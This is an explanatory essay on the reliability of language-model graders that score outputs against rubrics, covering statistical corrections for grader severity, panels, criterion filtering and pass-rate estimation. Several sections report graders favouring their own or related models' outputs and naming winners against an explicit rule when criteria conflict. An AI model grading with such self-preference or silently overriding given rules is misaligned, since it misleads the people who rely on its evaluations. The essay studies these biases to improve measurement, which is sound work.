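A threshold is easier to defend if outputs above it succeed at something the rubric didn't measure. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), agents analysed data on which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. One task was to find what characterises the regions of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. A program checked the final answer. Separately, four model graders read the record of each run and scored it against a rubric of decisions that any sound analysis should get right, such as choosing the correct comparison.

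The graders agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.93 and an average difference of 6.2 points between their scores for the same run. Successful runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric and failed runs averaged 45.8%. Yet the correlation between rubric score and success was only 0.24.

That figure understates the link because only 47 of the 792 graded runs succeeded, and a rare outcome keeps correlations low. If half the runs had succeeded, with the same average scores and spread, the correlation would have been about 0.46. A better measure is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run outscores a randomly chosen failed one, which was 79% (interval 70% to 88%).

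Even so, no threshold on the rubric score would separate success from failure well. Among the top tenth of runs by rubric score, 34.2% succeeded, so a threshold there would pass about two failed runs for every successful one and still miss nearly half of the successes. In the middle of the scale, the success rate didn't rise steadily with the score, so moving a threshold from, say, the fourth tenth to the sixth might not select better runs.

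The rubric scores can still be accurate, because an agent can make most decisions well and then reach a false conclusion through one late mistake. The program also rejects some valid conclusions that the researchers didn't expect. Diks and colleagues use the rubric only to diagnose how far an agent got and leave pass or fail to the program, which seems the right choice. If someone needs a standard for good progress, a high rubric score could serve as one.

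The success figures are also less certain than one would expect from 792 runs, because the successes came from few tasks. Even the best systems succeeded at least once on only four or five of the 24 tasks.

### Do the criteria measure different things?

A threshold on a total score makes sense only if the total combines distinct qualities sensibly. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat requests. Four graders compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

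For most pairs of qualities, the scores had rank correlations above 0.93. If that reflects a halo effect, a rule that requires a minimum score on each quality applies nearly the same test five times. But the correlations could also be high because better models really are more correct, more complete and better at writing. Comparing the graders with experts on answers that are strong in one quality and weak in another would better distinguish the two explanations.

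Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. The scores left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 87% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's figure fell to 70.8%. All of these graders are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current graders.

Random errors mostly cancel out in averages over 500 requests, so Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark rankings can be largely noise is too strong for those averages. Noise is a more serious problem when passing or failing a single output, because there is nothing to average. Calculating the total from the verdicts with a formula avoids unexplained overall judgments, but it can't correct the verdicts. K-Bench's overall scores are more exposed to such judgments because the graders judged them separately.

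### Defects in the rubric

Even with perfect verdicts, a threshold can't mean much if the rubric is defective. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* lists nine kinds of defect:

- subjective wording
- criteria that give the grader nothing to check against
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't match the task
- criteria too rigid to accept valid alternatives
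- redundant criteria
- criteria that an output can satisfy without doing the work
- weights that don't match importance

A rubric with missing criteria lets poor outputs pass the threshold, while rigid criteria make good outputs fail. If one criterion combines several requirements, an output that misses one of them loses all the credit for that criterion, unless the grader is lenient.

In the paper, 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that GPT-5.5, playing five different experts, judged less essential. The writers of those rubrics therefore disagreed with a model about what mattered, and some of them may have been right.

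Asking a model to look for defects doesn't seem reliable either. The researchers deliberately damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right defect, or correctly found none, 56.7% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified the defect 75.0% of the time, using measures such as how many criteria the simulated panel called essential. But the classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, whereas Claude saw only one version. Someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have a clean original, so the 75.0% overstates how well the classifier would work in practice.

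When the researchers merged several criteria into one, the rubric's average relevance score went up, because the merged criteria touched on more of the task's objectives. A designer who tried to raise that score could therefore merge criteria and end up with a rubric that is harder to grade.

### When the rubric leaves the trade-off open

Some rubrics list criteria without specifying how much each one matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one and is brief. Each answer meets two of the four criteria and fails the other two. If the criteria A meets are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin, so a rubric that permits both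 weightings does not determine which answer is better.

Their remedy is to calculate the difference between the two scores under every permitted set of weights and declare a winner only if the sign never changes. The same approach works for a pass threshold. Answer A scores between 0.30 and 0.70, depending on the weights. Under any of those weights, it passes at a threshold up to 0.30 and fails at a threshold above 0.70. At a threshold of 0.50, the rubric alone doesn't determine the result, so someone has to decide how much weight to give cost information relative to brevity.

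If the people who write a rubric don't decide how to handle conflicting criteria, the grader may do it for them without reporting it. Pan and colleagues gave six open models, with reasoning switched off, lists showing which of two responses did better on each criterion. They told the models not to name a winner if each response was better on something, and not to weight the criteria or count how many each response won. The models made no mistakes when one response was at least as good on every criterion. But when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. A model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the labels 577 times, and every time it was the response that won more criteria.

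Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Current graders can therefore apply a clear rule for conflicting criteria when they are given both the rule and the correct verdicts. But when GPT-6.1 Sol had to read the responses itself and the rubric left the trade-off open, it failed to state the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases.

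GPT-6.1 Sol had a clear rule not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted, but on real chat responses it still named one in 16 of 45 cases where human raters had agreed that there was a conflict. It may have followed the rule but scored the criteria differently from the raters, so that its own scores didn't conflict.

Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to people's scores on each criterion and compared the result with each person's overall choice. Over the same 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted that choice 0.6% of the time when it used the person's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of other people's scores for the same responses. Experts can therefore agree on the criteria, the weights and the threshold and still disagree with a grader about what passes, because the grader scores the criteria differently.

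## Which corrections work, and how far?

Only human labels can bring a grader's scores closer to an expert's standard, and even this correction can fail if the grader makes different errors on different models' outputs. The other corrections solve narrower problems. Severity models adjust for consistent differences between graders, panels of graders reduce random errors, and filtering removes criteria that graders apply inconsistently.

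### Putting graders on a common scale

When two outputs go to different graders, their scores aren't comparable until someone allows for severity. Exam designers have the same problem with human markers, and one of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. It estimates the quality of each output, the difficulty of each criterion, the severity of each grader, and a threshold for each step up the scale:

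log(P<sub>k</sub> ÷ P<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold<sub>k</sub>

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the grader gives score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the score just below. A yes-or-no criterion has only one step, so we can set its threshold to zero. Suppose a criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, a lenient grader has a severity of −0.5, and a strict grader has a severity of 0.5. The table gives the probability that each grader marks the criterion as met.

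| Quality of the output | Lenient grader | Strict grader | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 18% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 92% | 5 |

The graders differ in severity by one unit in every row, but the gap between their verdicts shrinks near the top of the scale. Adding 20 points to all of the strict grader's scores would therefore overrate the best outputs.

Suppose that the strict grader marks 62% of such criteria as met in output X, and the lenient grader marks 70% as met in output Y. The model estimates a quality of 1.5 for X and about 0.85 for Y, so X is better despite its lower score. These estimates depend on the two graders having scored some of the same outputs. Otherwise, a grader's low scores could mean either that the grader is strict or that it received a poor batch.

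The common scale has no natural zero, because adding one unit to the quality of every output and to the severity of every grader leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore choose a zero point by convention, such as the average severity. The model fits equally well if every grader is too lenient by the same amount, so analysts cannot detect this error from the fit. They need ratings from experts to find where an expert's pass threshold lies on the scale.

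*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared a scale based on human ratings with one based only on models' ratings, using social media comments rather than model outputs. People had rated the comments on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide, and nine language models rated up to 5,990 of them. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "lenient" rater here is one that flags more comments.

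On the human scale, all nine models were more lenient than the median person. This couldn't have been found from the models' ratings alone. The scale built from the models' ratings ordered the comments almost as the human scale did (Spearman correlation of 0.916), but it placed the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide much further apart.

A single severity figure also described each model poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every pairing of a model and an item, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Compared with their own average severity, the models were more willing to call a comment hate speech but generally less willing to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Correcting all of a model's ratings by the same amount would therefore make some less accurate.

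A model's severity also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS-120B, the odds of choosing the next higher answer fell by a factor of 1.84. A severity estimate therefore applies to a grader with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to estimate severity again.

### Checking one grader's consistency

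Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model to test a grader in two phases. They give the grader four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms. They then fit a graded response model:

P(score is at least k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold<sub>k</sub>)))

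The discrimination, a, is how sharply scores respond to differences in quality. Each prompt version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but an output's quality is the same across versions.

In the first phase, a grader has to meet two conditions. The spread in quality among outputs with the same score must vary by less than 10% between versions of the prompt. At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality must come from real differences between outputs rather than estimation error. Both cut-offs are conventions from other fields. Graders that meet them go on to the second phase, which compares their quality estimates with estimates from human ratings.

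The order makes sense, because a developer learns little about how an unstable grader will behave after a trivial edit by comparing it with humans. But a grader that makes the same mistake with all four prompts passes the first phase. The second phase may also miss a difference in severity. The statistical model assumes that quality is centred on zero, so if researchers fit it separately to the human and language model ratings, a grader that scores everything one point higher will mostly get lower thresholds instead of higher quality estimates.

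### Measuring self-preference in a regression

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a more general framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It lets researchers evaluate a grader and the systems it grades in the same analysis. With several graders and generators, the regression is

position on a hidden scale = constant + grader effect + generator effect + grader-by-generator effect

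Estimated cut-points divide a hidden scale into the scores that graders give, such as 1 to 10. The grader effect measures leniency, and the generator effect measures how good a system's outputs are. The grader-by-generator effect measures how much a grader's leniency depends on which system's output it is scoring.

Suppose a grader places its own outputs 0.6 units above where human raters place them, and a rival's outputs 0.2 units below. Its average leniency is 0.2 units, and its apparent self-preference is 0.8 units, the difference between the two gaps. K-Bench used the same kind of subtraction on average scores, but the regression also accounts for the limited range of the scale and, because it is Bayesian, gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

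The regression can't show why a grader favours its own outputs, because a preference for familiar prose, a repeated misreading and poor judgment can all produce the same grader-by-generator effect. Researchers still need matched controls to tell these causes apart.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so they show how to recover known effects but don't measure how large those effects are in real graders. They mention a common rule that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale as negligible. But on a yes-or-no criterion that half of outputs meet, a shift of 0.18 changes the share of "met" verdicts by about 4.5 percentage points, which is too large to ignore when systems have similar scores or many outputs score near a pass threshold.

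### What does a panel average out?

A panel reduces the errors that its members make independently. If each grader's errors have a standard deviation of s, and any two graders' errors have a correlation of r, the average of K graders has an error of

s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ K)

If each grader's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, averaging the scores of three graders with independent errors reduces it to 2.3 points. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging three scores reduces it only to 3.3 points, and adding more graders cannot reduce it below 2.8.

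Averaging graders' scores doesn't remove severity either, because the panel's offset is the average of its members' offsets. A majority vote follows the majority's standard, as when K-Bench's two more lenient graders outvoted the strict one.

Panels of graders became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) reported that a panel of three smaller models matched human judgments better than GPT-4 did. Those models are now obsolete, and more recent results suggest smaller benefits. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel that reduced GPT-5's self-preference on programming tasks but did not eliminate it, and current graders share many of their most confident errors.

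A panel can make better use of its votes by weighting them according to each grader's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly met criteria that a grader marks as met, and specificity is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as not met. If the graders' errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds that a criterion is met:

- A "met" vote multiplies them by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).
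- A "not met" vote multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

Suppose two lenient graders, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, vote "met", and a strict grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 votes "not met". If the odds start even, each "met" vote multiplies them by 2.375 and the "not met" vote multiplies them by 0.21. The criterion then has a 54% chance of being met, so the two lenient votes only slightly outweigh the strict one.

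But if the two lenient graders always make the same errors, the second vote adds no information. Counting their two votes as one lowers the chance that the criterion is met to 33%, so "not met" becomes the better verdict. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar weighted vote for deciding which criteria to keep, but doesn't use it in its experiments. Weighting votes this way would require human labels to estimate each grader's error rates, and more labels to find out which errors the graders share.

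### Should contestants grade one another?

Leaving the tested systems off the panel prevents them from scoring their own outputs. To prevent family preference, the organisers also have to leave out related models and any model whose outputs a tested system was trained on, but they may not be able to identify the models used in training. The best graders are often among the tested systems, so the remaining panel may be less accurate.

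Another option is to let models grade every model but themselves, but this can distort comparisons because different panels may grade different models. In K-Bench, removing only self-grades leaves GPT-5.6 Sol with an average of 8.10 from Qwen and Grok. Claude Opus 5 averages 7.61, about half a point lower, because its average still includes Sol's strict scores. If only Qwen and Grok grade the two models, Opus leads by about 0.1. The organisers should use the same graders for every model or adjust for grader severity before averaging.

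### Dropping criteria on which graders disagree

CalibratedRubric starts from a large set of criteria and keeps those on which graders usually agree. Each criterion gets a score:

measurability = (1 + number of outputs on which all graders agree) ÷ (2 + number of outputs graded)

A criterion scores 0.83 if the graders agree on nine of ten outputs, and 0.75 if they agree on eight. At 0.80, the strictest cut-off Chen and colleagues tested, only the first criterion is kept. The panel then grades the outputs on the remaining criteria by majority vote. The method needs at least three graders, because agreement between only two provides no separate check on which criteria are reliable.

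On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering raised the kappa between the panel and the humans from 0.604 to 0.743. On two sets of financial tasks, it raised agreement from about 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97. The financial results are weaker evidence because the reference verdicts came from language models, and graders that agree with each other on a criterion will naturally also tend to match a reference made by graders.

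Filtering reduces coverage. It removed more than half of the criteria in both financial sets, keeping 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. Chen and colleagues' results table doesn't include these counts for the legal tasks, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from leaving out difficult material. A criterion that models can't grade reliably can still matter a great deal to experts, and it may be better to rewrite it or have a person grade it.

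Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering also doesn't fully correct the language models' leniency relative to humans. In JudgmentBench, the models marked 55.6% to 62.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 47.1% for the humans. Measuring agreement among graders can't reveal a leniency they all share. On the legal tasks, a criterion's measurability had a correlation of only 0.127 with how well the graders matched the humans.

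The softer cut-off is still better than a rule that keeps a criterion only if every grader agrees on every output. That rule keeps fewer criteria as a benchmark adds systems, even though the criteria haven't changed. If three graders each make independent errors 4.5% of the time, they agree on a given output about 87% of the time. The rule then keeps about 25% of the criteria with ten systems, 6% with 20 and 0.4% with 40.

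Chen and colleagues then choose a small set of the surviving criteria that best separates the systems. For one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way were enough to reach a correlation of 0.95 with a reference ranking, whereas 131 were needed when criteria were chosen at random. This saves a lot of grading if the purpose is to rank systems.

The same selection is risky for a pass threshold. A criterion that every system meets can't help rank them, so the method discards it. But that criterion might be a safety requirement that the next system fails. The method also gives more weight to criteria that separate systems well, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to users. Whoever sets a threshold should put the essential criteria back and recheck the threshold, because removing criteria changes what a given score means.

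### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

A scoring program can keep every criterion but give uncertain verdicts less influence. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, do this with conformal calibration, which compares each new verdict with a set of labelled ones. They ask the grader about the same criterion in six wordings. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and the discrepancy measures how far the six answers are from unanimous. If five of the six are "met", for example, the discrepancy is 1/6.

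For each of about 2,000 labelled verdicts, the program measures the distance between the share of "met" answers and the correct label. A new verdict's weight is then

weight = (1 + number of labelled verdicts with at least as large a discrepancy) ÷ (1 + number of labelled verdicts)

Suppose 399 of 1,999 labelled verdicts have a discrepancy of at least 1/6. A verdict with a five-to-one split, which has a discrepancy of 1/6, then gets a weight of 0.20. A unanimous verdict has a discrepancy of zero, so it always gets a weight of 1. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

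Pan and colleagues report that, on five benchmarks, this method identified the human-preferred response more often than other weightings did. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader and equal weights, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 78.0%. A simpler alternative, asking the same question several times with more randomness, raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on one benchmark but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on another.

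The method has a limited mathematical guarantee. For any value α, the probability that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of α or less is at most α. This limits how often the program wrongly discounts a correct verdict, but not how often it gives a wrong verdict a high weight. If a grader gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings, its verdict gets the full weight of 1. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled verdicts resemble the new ones. Pan and colleagues took their labelled verdicts from a separate collection covering many subjects, which may not match a particular benchmark.

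Choosing the better of two responses is also a different task from deciding whether one is good enough. Suppose an output meets four of five equally weighted criteria and scores 80%. If the four "met" verdicts are unanimous and keep a weight of 1, while the "not met" verdict has a weight of 0.20, the score rises to 4 ÷ 4.2, or 95%. The output now passes an 85% threshold because the "not met" verdict was uncertain. If that criterion concerned medical safety, human review would be better than reducing its weight.

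### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Human labels can correct a pass rate if experts and the grader have both judged a sample of the outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The outputs that a grader passes are a mixture of good ones that it correctly passes and poor ones that it wrongly passes:

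observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 60% of outputs. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.40 ÷ 0.75, which is about 53%. Of every 100 outputs, the grader correctly passes about 51 and wrongly passes about 9.

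With these error rates, the grader overstates true pass rates below 80% and understates those above it, so it can overstate one system's rate and understate another's. When nearly all outputs are good, the grader has few chances to pass a poor one but many to fail a good one.

For a rubric with a pass threshold, sensitivity and specificity have to be measured on the final pass/fail result for the whole output. Error rates for single criteria aren't enough, because the effect of an error depends on the scoring rule and on which errors occur together. The correction adjusts only the overall pass rate. It can't identify which nine of the 60 passing outputs should have failed, so it doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept or reject a particular output.

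### How much uncertainty does the correction add?

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the observed pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainties in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The grader scores n outputs, and the experts' sample contains m₀ poor outputs and m₁ good ones.

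Suppose the grader in the example scored 1,000 outputs and the experts' sample contained 100 good and 100 poor ones. The raw 60% has a margin of error of only 3 points, but it measures the share of outputs the grader passes, not the share that are good. The corrected 53% has a margin of about 7 points. Grading an unlimited number of outputs would reduce that only to 5.7 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the experts' sample.

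In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates. They then tried the correction on human preferences between chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The correction reduced the bias for all six systems tested, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

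The experts' labels alone can also be used to estimate the pass rate. If experts judged 200 randomly chosen outputs and the true pass rate was 53%, the margin of error would be 6.9 points, about the same as the corrected estimate's. The model's 1,000 verdicts would therefore have added little or no precision.

Lee and colleagues calculate when their correction does better than using the same number of human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at a true rate of 50%, where the correction has the greatest advantage. None of the seven graders they tested on the chatbot preferences met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction does better depends on the task as well as the grader.

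A newer method, called PPI++, starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample)

If experts passed 52% of the sample, and the grader passed 58% of the sample and 60% of all outputs, then with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 53%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader barely distinguishes good outputs from poor ones, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' grades. The older formula becomes very unstable for such a grader because its denominator approaches zero.

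PPI++ usually needs labels from the generator under test, and the labeled sample must be representative. The Rogan–Gladen formula works even if the share of good outputs differs between the labeled sample and the outputs being tested, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on both, so it is more convenient for reusing old labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, any method that combines its verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. A study that would need 400 expert labels would still need at least 200. The paper found even smaller reductions in practice. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available grader. It may not apply when a grader has a reference answer or a very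 specific criterion, since checking an answer can be much easier than producing it.

### When error rates differ between generators

It is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. With shared error rates, the corrected difference between two systems is

corrected difference = raw difference ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

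The denominator is less than 1 unless the grader is perfect, so the correction makes every raw difference larger. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, so does the corrected one.

Correcting pass rates for grader error can increase the bias from self-preference if we use the same error rates for every model. Suppose half of the grader's own outputs and half of a rival model's outputs deserve to pass. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both sets, but its specificity is 0.80 on the rival's outputs and 0.70 on its own. It therefore passes 57.5% of the rival's outputs and 62.5% of its own. If we correct both rates using a specificity of 0.80, the rival's rate becomes 50%, which is correct, but the grader's becomes 56.7%. Its unearned lead grows from 5 to 6.7 percentage points.

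Fiedler found a much larger error in a test with known correct answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded their answers. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
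| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with error rates shared across the models multiplied its false lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as the grader and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. The intervals still excluded zero, so they gave readers no reason to doubt which model was ahead. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake but left the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

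Checking the error rates would have revealed a warning sign. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0 for a grader that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating this figure separately for each generator and reporting the difference.

The check doesn't catch every failure. On maths questions, Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The difference in Mistral Large's error rates wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6). When two systems are nearly tied, a small difference in error rates is enough to produce a false winner.

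*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, which includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. That would help if a grader made more mistakes on, say, long answers. But researchers need more evidence about the grader's errors for each group they add.

### What to report with a score or pass rate

Fiedler's checklist asks researchers to state whether a result is raw or corrected, how they corrected it, where the labels came from, and which sources of error the interval covers. It also asks for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and for any difference between generators. If these figures look bad, researchers should weaken their claim rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

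Rubric grading requires some further details:

- the grader's exact version, settings and prompt, the date of grading, and what material it could see
- the full rubric, with its weights, scoring rule and any criteria that the researchers removed
- the number of verdicts that were missing or that the grader declined to give
- each grader's scores separately, along with any relation between a grader and the systems under test
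- where the pass threshold came from, and how the pass rate changes if the threshold moves by a few points
- how far experts agree with one another on the same outputs

When comparing two systems, the most useful figure is the difference between their results under the same graders, with an interval that accounts for both systems having done the same tasks. For a pass rate, readers need to know how the result relates to an expert's standard. In the earlier example, the researchers could report that 53% of outputs would satisfy the experts, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 60%. They would add that the grader passed 60% of 1,000 outputs, that experts labelled 200 outputs from the same system, and that the grader passed 20% of the poor ones and failed 5% of the good ones.
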